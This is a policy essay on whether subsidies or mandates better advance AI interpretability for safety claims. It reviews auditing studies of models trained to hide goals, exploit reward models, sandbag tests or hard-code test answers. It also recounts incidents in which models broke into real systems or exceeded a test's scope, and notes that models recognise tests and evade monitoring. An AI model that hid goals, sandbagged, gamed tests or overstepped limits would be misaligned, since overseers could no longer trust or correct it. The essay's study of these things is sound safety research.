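# Research Subsidies or Regulatory Mandates: Two Ways to Advance Interpretability for AI Safety

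## Interpretability, safety claims and the two policy levers

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings in terms people can understand. It mainly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments that want more interpretability research have two main levers. A mandate is a legal duty, backed by penalties, to carry out, show or achieve something. A research subsidy is public support that lowers the cost of research or raises its reward. Policy advocates who agree that the research matters for safety disagree about which lever to use. Either can probably produce more interpretability work, but it is much less clear which would produce understanding good enough to support a claim that a model is safe.

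### Why developers cannot read a model's reasons

If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, a programmer wrote the instructions for tipping, and a colleague can read them. Nobody writes down the rules by which a language model summarises a contract or refuses a request. Its developers choose a design, training data and a training procedure, and the procedure then adjusts billions of numbers in small steps until the model's outputs score well. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares training to growing a plant, where the grower provides water, light and a trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape.

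Developers have all of those numbers and can record every calculation the model performs, but single numbers do not correspond to ideas. A model consists of many simple units, called neurons, each more or less active for a given input. Early work on image models found some neurons that responded to one recognisable thing, such as a car or a wheel. Amodei recounts that when Anthropic's researchers looked for such neurons in language models, they found a few clear cases, but most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. They call this superposition. Each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, which allows a network to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

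Researchers have several ways to interpret a model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained on that activity to detect one thing chosen in advance, such as whether the statement the model is processing is true. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that matches a single concept. Researchers extract many features at once with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. A circuit is a group of features that act on one another in sequence. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". With the newest tools, a language model takes in a snapshot of another model's activity and describes what it represents in sentences that are easy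 to read but can be wrong.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's features. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This kind of experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

*A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), defines interpretability as inquiry into what causes a model's behaviour. This causal aim separates it from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for a model's decision after the fact. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. A separate program can vary the applicant's income and debts, measure how the score changes, and report that debt weighed most. That explanation may describe the relation between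 inputs and score well but still misdescribe how the model reached its decision, since different internal processes can yield the same scores. A law that demands only "an explanation" lets a company supply the cheaper, post-hoc kind.

### What a safety claim requires

A safety claim is a specific statement about a model's risk that evidence can support or undermine. "This model has no hidden goal" is a safety claim if a hidden goal is defined as an aim that the model acquired in training, that steers its behaviour in some circumstances, and that its ordinary answers do not reveal. "This model is safe" is too vague. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for letting a model write software inside a bank might combine the claim about hidden goals with claims about monitoring and about what the model can reach on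 the bank's network. A developer with weak evidence on hidden goals could rely more on the monitoring.

Tests of behaviour cannot settle the claim about hidden goals, because a sufficiently capable model with a hidden goal might behave under test exactly as a model without one would. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but should not be relied on. Evidence from inside the model could in principle distinguish the two cases.

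However, interpretability work should meet four demanding conditions to count as evidence for a safety claim. These conditions are a reasonable test for both mandates and subsidies.

1. **The work must be faithful to the model.** The account that researchers give has to match the computation that produces the behaviour. They can check this where they have ground truth, meaning a known correct answer, such as a flaw that colleagues planted in a model before handing it over for inspection.
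2. **It must cover the behaviour at issue.** One discovery is enough to show that a model has a hidden goal. Showing that it has none takes a search that would have found the goal had it been there. Amodei reports that Anthropic identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized and by now long superseded model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures the search reached about 3 per cent of what there was to find.
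3. **It must work on frontier models.** Larger models are more complicated, and a technique that succeeds on a small research model may fail on a large one or cost too much to run. Amodei recommends the field to academics partly because much of it needs no huge computing resources, which is good for recruitment but means that many results will come from models that nobody worries about.
4. **Outsiders must be able to check it.** A developer has an obvious interest in a clean result.

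A recent agreement shows how easily the last condition can be left out. In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in which they agreed to work with external auditors. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Outsiders could not tell whether an audit on those terms was done well.

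### Why developers might do too little, or enough

Subsidies and mandates would add little if frontier developers would do this work anyway. Developers may not, partly because of spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people who didn't pay for it. If a company publishes a good method for finding hidden goals, its rivals can use it too. The payoff is also distant and uncertain. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends putting interpretability on the federal list of research priorities, which is meant for high-risk work that industry tends to neglect when it offers no immediate commercial return.

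But developers have private reasons to study how their models work internally. Engineers are more likely to fix a fault if they can find its cause than if they can see only the bad output. Some customers will pay for explanations. Mortgage lenders, for instance, must by law be able to explain their decisions, and Amodei says Anthropic hopes to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in such industries. Developers also have their reputations to consider, at least where the public can compare what companies do.

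Not all of these motives encourage work on the claim about hidden goals. A lender, for example, wants to know why a model rejected one applicant. A company could become very good at explaining such individual decisions and still be unable to say whether the model has aims that never show up in lending. So the case for public action does not depend on developers neglecting interpretability altogether, since they may invest only in the parts that sell.

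### Forms of mandate

Mandates come in three forms, which differ in how much a government has to know before it can write them.

The least demanding mandate is a duty to disclose practices. It might require a developer to publish which interpretability tests it ran before releasing a model and what it concluded about hidden goals, but a company that ran no tests could comply by saying so. Amodei supports this type of rule, arguing that companies would learn from each other and the public could see which ones behave responsibly.

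A duty to apply a method specifies which test companies must run. For example, a law might require them to search the features of every new model above a certain size for signs of deception. Lawmakers would then need to know which method works, and Amodei opposes such a rule at this stage because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He runs a company that would be subject to the rule, which is a reason for some caution, but whether his objection is right depends on the state of the methods.

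A mandate can require a result and let the developer choose the method. For example, it could prohibit developers from releasing a model unless they show, to a stated level of confidence, that it has no hidden goal. Lawmakers would not need to take a position on probes or circuits, but they would need a way to measure success. If no existing technology can meet the target, the mandate is a technology-forcing rule, and the government is betting that the threat of penalties will lead to the technology being developed.

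### Forms of subsidy

The Federation of American Scientists' memo gives an unusually full list of ways to pay for interpretability research. The main ones differ in when the government pays, and therefore in who loses money if the research fails.

| Form | What the government does | Who bears the loss if the research fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays researchers in advance for a proposed project | Mostly the government |
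| Tax credit | Reduces the tax of companies that fund the research, or of those that adopt interpretable systems | Company and government share it |
| Computing and model access | Provides processors, or a means of studying large models from the inside | Mostly the government |
| Prize | Pays whoever reaches, or comes closest to, a stated goal | Mostly the contestants |
| Purchase commitment (or advance market commitment) | Promises in advance to buy a product that meets a stated standard | Mostly the would-be seller |
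| Buying of first resort | Acts as an early customer before a private market exists | Seller and government share it |

Prizes and purchase commitments, like a duty to achieve a result, require someone to define success in advance. Grants avoid this problem because a panel can fund a promising idea without knowing where it will lead, but they give the government less assurance of getting anything usable.

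Access to models bears directly on two of the four conditions, work on frontier models and checking by outsiders. *AI Action Plan RFI*, David Bau's submission to the US government, asks for dedicated computing resources for interpretability and sustained funding for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers examine a model's computations without giving them a copy of its parameters. Bau directs the service and so has a stake in the request. A government can buy processors, but frontier developers own the most capable models, and opening those to outside researchers requires either the developers' consent or a legal duty, so the subsidy may need a mandate as well.

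Governments can organise research as well as pay for it. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a research consortium with fast, flexible funding. The Federation of American Scientists recommends agreements under which federal laboratories, AI companies and interpretability groups would look for weaknesses in models together. One such agreement, on a different subject, has already produced a test of 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The company Scale AI developed the test with the US government's AI testing centre, which chose the topic. The test measures models' answers and involves no study of their internals, so it is a precedent only for the form of cooperation.

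Procurement preferences share features with both mandates and subsidies. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that agencies buying AI for high-stakes uses should favour more interpretable systems, for instance by marking down bids for systems whose inner workings are poorly understood. This places a requirement on sellers, as a mandate does, but a company that ignores it loses a sale and faces no penalty, as with a subsidy. Agencies would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which the Federation concedes is currently difficult to define.

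### The US testing centre and its three names

Several American proposals assign work to one small federal body, which has changed its name twice. The Biden administration announced it on 1 November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). In June 2025, NIST announced a plan to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). Its present name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, which Reuters used on 12 October 2026 (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A presidential order issued two weeks earlier very probably prompted the change (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026).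 The order told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but it defines the new term by the old one's statutory definition (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

The centre's tasks have changed less than its name since 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists them as voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations focused on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list also mentions covert, malicious behaviour, but in connection with foreign adversaries' AI systems. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A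 mandate that relied on CAISSI to check developers' claims about hidden goals would need to give it more money, legal powers and a duty to publish.

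## Experiments on whether interpretability can support a safety claim

Researchers have tested interpretability methods on models in which they planted flaws, and developers now use some of these methods on models they sell. This work suggests that the methods can help an investigator find a hidden goal or understand why a model misbehaved, but it does not yet support the claim that a model has no hidden goal. A mandate could therefore require developers to audit their models and publish the results. Developers could not currently comply with a rule that required proof that no hidden goal exists, because nobody knows how to provide it.

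### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

A single discovery is enough to show that a model has a hidden goal. The value of a clean result, however, depends on the audit's detection rate, the share of real flaws it finds. Researchers can measure that rate only when they know which flaws a model has.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and that an audit catches half of them with no false positives. It passes 950 models, 50 of which have a hidden goal, so a clean result reduces the risk from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. An audit that caught 99 of the 100 would pass 901 models, only one of which would have a hidden goal. Either audit would be useful to a developer looking for faults, but a safety case needs a detection rate close to 99 per cent.

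False alarms matter too. An audit that flags almost every model will miss few hidden goals, but a developer who cannot tell which warnings are real will probably start to ignore them.

Anthropic met a similar difficulty in a simpler search. During security tests meant to be simulations, a misconfiguration left its Claude models connected to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three such incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but it had overlooked another set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The larger search is much better evidence that no comparable incident was missed, because it covered more transcripts and caught every known incident.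 Searching a model for a hidden goal is harder because nobody is sure what one looks like, whereas Anthropic's searchers knew what a break-in looks like in a transcript.

### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known test with a planted goal is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. The goal involved reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. A language model can exploit biases in a reward model to get high scores for worse answers. The researchers taught a language model about a list of supposed biases and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited others on the list that its training had never rewarded, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers then trained it to conceal that aim.

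Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had its parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages, as a customer would. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, notes that three of the four found the goal. These were the three teams with full access, and they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to trick the model into revealing itself, and searches of the training data.

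The experiment shows that people can find a hidden goal without knowing what to look for, even in a model trained to conceal it. It is weaker evidence about interpretability in particular, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included documents about the biases. It also tested only one model, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Because that model had a hidden goal, the experiment didn't measure how often the same teams would wrongly report one in a model without it. The result supports the claim that this model has a hidden goal, but it gives little help to a developer who wants to claim that a model has none.

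### A benchmark of 56 flawed models

To measure detection rates, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Most of the main results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers produced each behaviour in four ways. They trained the model either on sample conversations that show the behaviour or on 40,000 fictional documents that describe it, and then used either a milder or a stronger method to train it not to confess.

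The auditor was also an AI agent, running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it that each model had a planted behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

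| What the agent could use | Does the tool work on the model's internals? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text fragments for the model to continue, written by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation, written by a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus opening words forced on the model's answers, written by a helper model | No | 51.6% |
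| Chat, plus summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering", which alters internal activity to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. They work because a model trained to withhold information in a chat may reveal it when continuing plain text, and because a helper model can try many different text fragments. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

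The five tools that examine a model's internals helped on the easiest targets, models trained on documents and then with the milder method, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, but they mattered in individual cases. One model had a planted scepticism about AI regulation, which the agent found in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features related to AI governance, asked the model about policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in sentences, and in 15 with each of two tools that don't use the model's internals.

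The agent often failed to use helpful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. The sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent then followed false leads. An account drawn from a model's internals can evidently be as unfaithful as a poor post-hoc explanation.

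The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 per cent on the hardest. If hidden goals in real models were as hard to find as those in the hardest type, an audit that found nothing would only reduce the 10 per cent risk in the earlier example to about 8 per cent. This estimate is generous, because the agent had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a weak investigator by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

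Outsiders can check AuditBench's results because the researchers released the models, the agent and the code. The planted behaviours are known, so anyone can also test whether a tool's account of a model is faithful. The benchmark's coverage is harder to judge. The narrow extra training used to plant the behaviours changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so goals that emerge gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find. The benchmark also uses a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, which is well behind the frontier. AuditBench can support the claim that one tool finds certain planted behaviours more often than another, but not the claim that a model has no hidden behaviour, because all 56 of its models have one.

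### What happened when some models were innocent

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. The experiment studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test, and it did include models that were not sandbagging. A model that hides its ability to help with a cyberattack might be released to the public with fewer safeguards than it needs.

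A "red team" of three or four people trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, which performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, so anyone with the password could confirm that the ability was there. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. These auditors, a "blue team" of similar size, then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to detect deception.

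The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, and with permission to train the models, it classified two out of five correctly, still slightly fewer than random guessing would on average.

Much of the failure came from methods that rely on a model's answers. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, and they did it too closely for the blue team to notice. The probes did better, correctly signalling deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But odd behaviour in the innocent models also triggered them, and the blue team had no good way to tell true alarms from false ones. After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and more probes, and found no strong evidence that these would have changed the result.

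The most useful finding, which had little to do with interpretability, was that training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full performance. This worked on every sandbagger. The method was less useful for detecting sandbagging, because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too. But a developer could still use it to support the narrower safety claim that a test result reflects the model's real ability, without determining whether the model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

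This is the clearest negative result on whether auditors can clear a model. The test was harsh because the red team set out to defeat the auditors, and ordinary training has no such opponent. The experiment used only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team, so the researchers could not estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from Llama 3.3 70B, so the experiment is limited in model scale, as AuditBench is.

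### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether features from a sparse autoencoder could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests missing from its training data. Classifiers built on a small number of features did well on familiar kinds of requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders as a result.

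The DeepMind comparison is more relevant to monitoring than to auditing, because a probe detects only what its maker chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders are attractive because they might reveal something nobody thought to look for, which is what a search for an unknown goal requires. The comparison does not test this advantage. AuditBench partly does, and found it only in scattered cases.

In December 2025 the team described a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now start from a safety problem, prefer problems where their skills give them an advantage, and measure progress by experiment. A researcher might use a probe, or simply read the model's written reasoning, if that solves the problem.

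Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from that year, often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour under test was hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed internal activity associated with this recognition, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. Unlike most academic work, the experiment used a frontier model of its day. It supports the modest but valuable claim that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. It does not show how the model would behave in situations that the tests never covered.

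### How developers use interpretability now

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while work on tools that translate internal activity into text has progressed further. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on models in commercial use, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

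One reason for the change is that other safety methods may be getting weaker. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This finding comes from the model's system card, the developer's published report on its abilities and risks. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers can learn less from what a model writes, they need better evidence from its internals, even if interpretability can't yet provide it.

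Unlike the published experiments, the monitors largely meet the condition about frontier models. They do poorly on outside checking because only Anthropic can currently compare a monitor's reports with what the model went on to do. Their faithfulness is also uncertain, since a tool of this type improved on plain chat for only 8 of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench. Such a monitor could support the claim that a developer is more likely to catch certain kinds of misbehaviour as they happen, but a safety case would also need other safeguards.

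Anthropic's team also investigates misbehaviour after it happens. In one case, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Lindsey observes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability.

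Here the investigators know that something went wrong and where to look, so they need much less coverage than an auditor searching for an unknown flaw. Their conclusions can still be contentious. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who points to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled the matter better. In the AISI case, an independent report appeared alongside the company's own, so readers can compare the two.

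### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the more detailed attempts by a developer to make a safety case. It concerns misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended. According to the report, unknown misalignment that is both severe and present across most situations is "very unlikely", and the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is "low".

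Much of the argument depends on an earlier claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight on purpose. The company's failure to find serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none if the models are bad at hiding it, but much weaker evidence otherwise. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

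METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had already questioned this kind of inference. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about sensitivity, or detection rate. The model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

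Its October review of the August report is more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judge the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

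METR's review lends support to the claim that the model probably could not cause a catastrophe in secret, but almost none to the claim that it would not try. A developer can make the first claim without any interpretability research, because a model too weak to cause such a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its goals are. But this argument stops working as models become more capable, and the developer then needs evidence about the model's goals, or safeguards that work even if those goals are bad.

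Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and gave the company the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The published review was critical, and it was better than no outside check. But reviewers cannot test whether an interpretability result is faithful to the model by reading a company's account of its evidence.

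### What a mandate could require today

Outsiders can repeat the experiments on fairly small models, but the work on frontier models takes place inside the companies that sell them. A mandate could reduce this gap without prescribing a method. For example, it could require a developer to plant flaws in copies of its own frontier model, give them to outside auditors along with copies that have no planted flaws, and publish how many flaws the auditors found and how many false positives they reported. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the flaws. In AuditBench, the average success rate on the hardest type of model was less than half that on the easiest, so a developer that chose the flaws itself could make its audits look good by planting easy ones.

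Requiring a particular method would be riskier. Lawmakers acting in early 2025 might reasonably have chosen sparse autoencoders, then among the field's most prominent tools. If they had, developers would now be spending money on a technique that gave AuditBench's agent little help and that DeepMind's team has put aside. Amodei's objection to such rules seems right so far, but it is much weaker against a duty to measure and publish.

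A duty to publish would also produce evidence that the field lacks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on investigations for METR, wants developers and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and share as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

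Subsidies would have to pay for both better methods and better ways of testing them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an audit catches at least 99 per cent of a class of flaws, researchers would need to run it on about 300 independently flawed models and miss none. AuditBench has 56 models that share 14 behaviours, and its agent misses most of them with most tools. Researchers would also need many models without flaws to measure false alarms, and planted flaws that resemble those ordinary training might produce. Even a perfect score would be evidence only about flaws like the planted ones, so researchers would still need some reason to believe that a real hidden goal would look similar.

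## What economic theory predicts about mandates and subsidies

Economic theory gives two reasons to expect too little interpretability research. Developers do not bear all the harm their models might do, and they do not receive all the benefits of what they discover. Each problem calls for its own policy, so the case for combining a mandate with a research subsidy is fairly strong in principle. The case is much weaker when regulators cannot tell good research from work that merely looks good. A mandate may then produce very little understanding, and adding even a generous subsidy may not help.

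### Two market failures

The argument comes from environmental economics. A factory pays for its labour and steel, so it has a reason to use them sparingly, but it pays nothing for the damage its smoke does to other people. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) pairs this problem with an opposite one. A firm that develops a cleaner process pays for all the research, but its competitors learn from the result and its customers get part of the gain through lower prices. Markets therefore tend to produce too much pollution and too little new technology, and technology for reducing pollution is subject to both failures.

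Interpretability research is in a similar position. If a model with a hidden goal did serious damage, its developer would lose money and reputation, but most of the loss would probably fall on other people. The developer therefore has too little reason to look for hidden goals, and even less because some of the benefits of its research go to others. A mandate addresses the harm to other people by penalizing developers for neglect, while a subsidy addresses the spillover of research benefits.

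Neither policy can fully replace the other. A charge on pollution increases the return to inventing cleaner technology, but the inventor still captures only part of that return. A subsidy may lead to the invention, but firms that can pollute for free have little reason to install it. An article in Grist states the general principle that two market failures need two policy instruments, and refers to studies in which combining carbon pricing with research support costs less than either policy alone.

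Jaffe and colleagues consider a price on emissions the most important single element of a cost-effective policy, and warn that supporting technology can be costly as a substitute for it. But they make an exception for governments that are unwilling to regulate, because research support may be one of the main tools they have left. They also note that governments can fund research now but find it hard to make credible promises about future rules. This matters for any technology-forcing rule about AI, because a developer that doubts the rule will survive until its deadline has less reason to invest in meeting it.

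The comparison with pollution has a serious weakness because regulators can measure emissions but not the risk from a model's hidden goal. A government can charge for each tonne of carbon dioxide and let every firm find the cheapest way to emit less. A duty to do interpretability research instead regulates one possible way of reducing the harm, without charging developers for the harm itself. According to Jaffe and colleagues, economists largely agree that flexible incentives are more likely than prescriptive rules to keep the cost of compliance low. By that reasoning, it would be better to require developers to show that a model's risk is low, using any evidence that convinces the regulator, than to require them to use interpretability, but the regulator would have to be able to judge the evidence.

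### Combining a tax with research subsidies

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) contains the best-known formal argument for using both instruments. In its model, an economy makes its output from a "clean" input and a "dirty" one, and scientists work on improving whichever they expect to be more profitable. Dirty technology starts well ahead. Because inventions build on earlier ones and the more advanced sector has the larger market, all research goes into the dirty input. The dirty technology's lead grows until the environment collapses.

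The best policy in the model includes a tax on the dirty input, which limits damage now, and a subsidy for clean research, which changes what scientists work on. It also includes a subsidy that corrects monopoly pricing of machines. A government could redirect research with the tax alone, but it would usually need a higher tax and would lose more output in the short run. In one numerical example, the initial tax had to be 40 times as high without the research subsidy, though the ratio is this large partly because the tax in the combined policy was very low.

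Acemoglu and colleagues also find that the government can eventually withdraw the subsidy, because scientists will work on clean technology without encouragement once it is far enough ahead. But a temporary subsidy can prevent disaster only if clean inputs easily replace dirty ones. With the values used in the numerical examples, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of the dirty input must reduce its use, relative to the clean input, by at least 1.5 per cent. If the two inputs are complements, so that the economy needs more of both to grow, no temporary research subsidy can prevent disaster.

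Interpretability does not fit the optimistic case well, because it does not replace language models. It is closer to a variant in which research can make existing machines either more productive or less polluting. In that variant, subsidies can still prevent disaster, but they have to be permanent, and they slow growth by drawing researchers away from work on productivity. Combining a tax with a subsidy is still justified, provided that research has spillovers or patents expire. If the analogy holds, governments should expect to pay for interpretability research for as long as developers keep building new kinds of models.

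The model also assumes that the government can tell clean research from dirty. This simplification is reasonable for solar panels and coal plants, but less so for AI, where a project described as interpretability might produce a faithful explanation of an AI system, a better commercial product, or an attractive diagram that explains little.

### Paying for what a regulator can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests do not cover. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography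 pupils answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

In the basic model, the worker receives a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with measured performance. The worker divides effort so that the last hour spent on each task brings the same reward. A bonus for one task therefore encourages work in general and makes every other task relatively less attractive.

In an important special case, the best bonus for measured work is zero. Suppose a job has two tasks, only one of which can be measured, and the job is worth nothing to the employer if the worker neglects the unmeasured task entirely. The worker is willing to put in a certain number of hours without any bonus and doesn't mind how they are divided. If the employer pays a fixed wage, it can ask for a sensible mixture of the two tasks. If it adds any bonus for the measured task, the worker puts every hour into that task and the employer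 gets nothing of value. This result holds even if the worker is indifferent to risk.

A mandate with a checklist creates much the same problem. Suppose a law requires developers to publish an interpretability report on each new model and fines them if the report falls short. A regulator can count the tests a developer ran and the features it labelled, but it is much harder to judge whether the work is faithful to the model and covers enough of it. A larger fine will lead developers to spend more of their researchers' time on what the regulator counts.

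A grant is closer to a fixed wage, which is an argument for using grants where quality is hard to measure. But if a researcher's next grant depends on how many papers the last one produced, the funder is in effect paying a bonus for papers. Proposing a new method and trying it on a small model will often lead to a paper sooner than checking how many flaws an established method misses in a large model, although a safety case may need the check more. Jaffe and colleagues see the same danger in public research programmes, where poor assessment methods can encourage projects that "look good". They still want agencies to evaluate their programmes systematically, because otherwise nobody can learn which policies work.

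The case for a fixed wage assumes that the worker will do some of the unmeasured task without a bonus. This seems plausible for an academic who is curious about how AI models work, but less so for a company under commercial pressure, which might do nothing without a mandate. The economic model is more favorable to regulation if doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, because rewarding the measured task then helps with both. For example, developers that must publish their detection rates on planted flaws might build tools that also find real ones.

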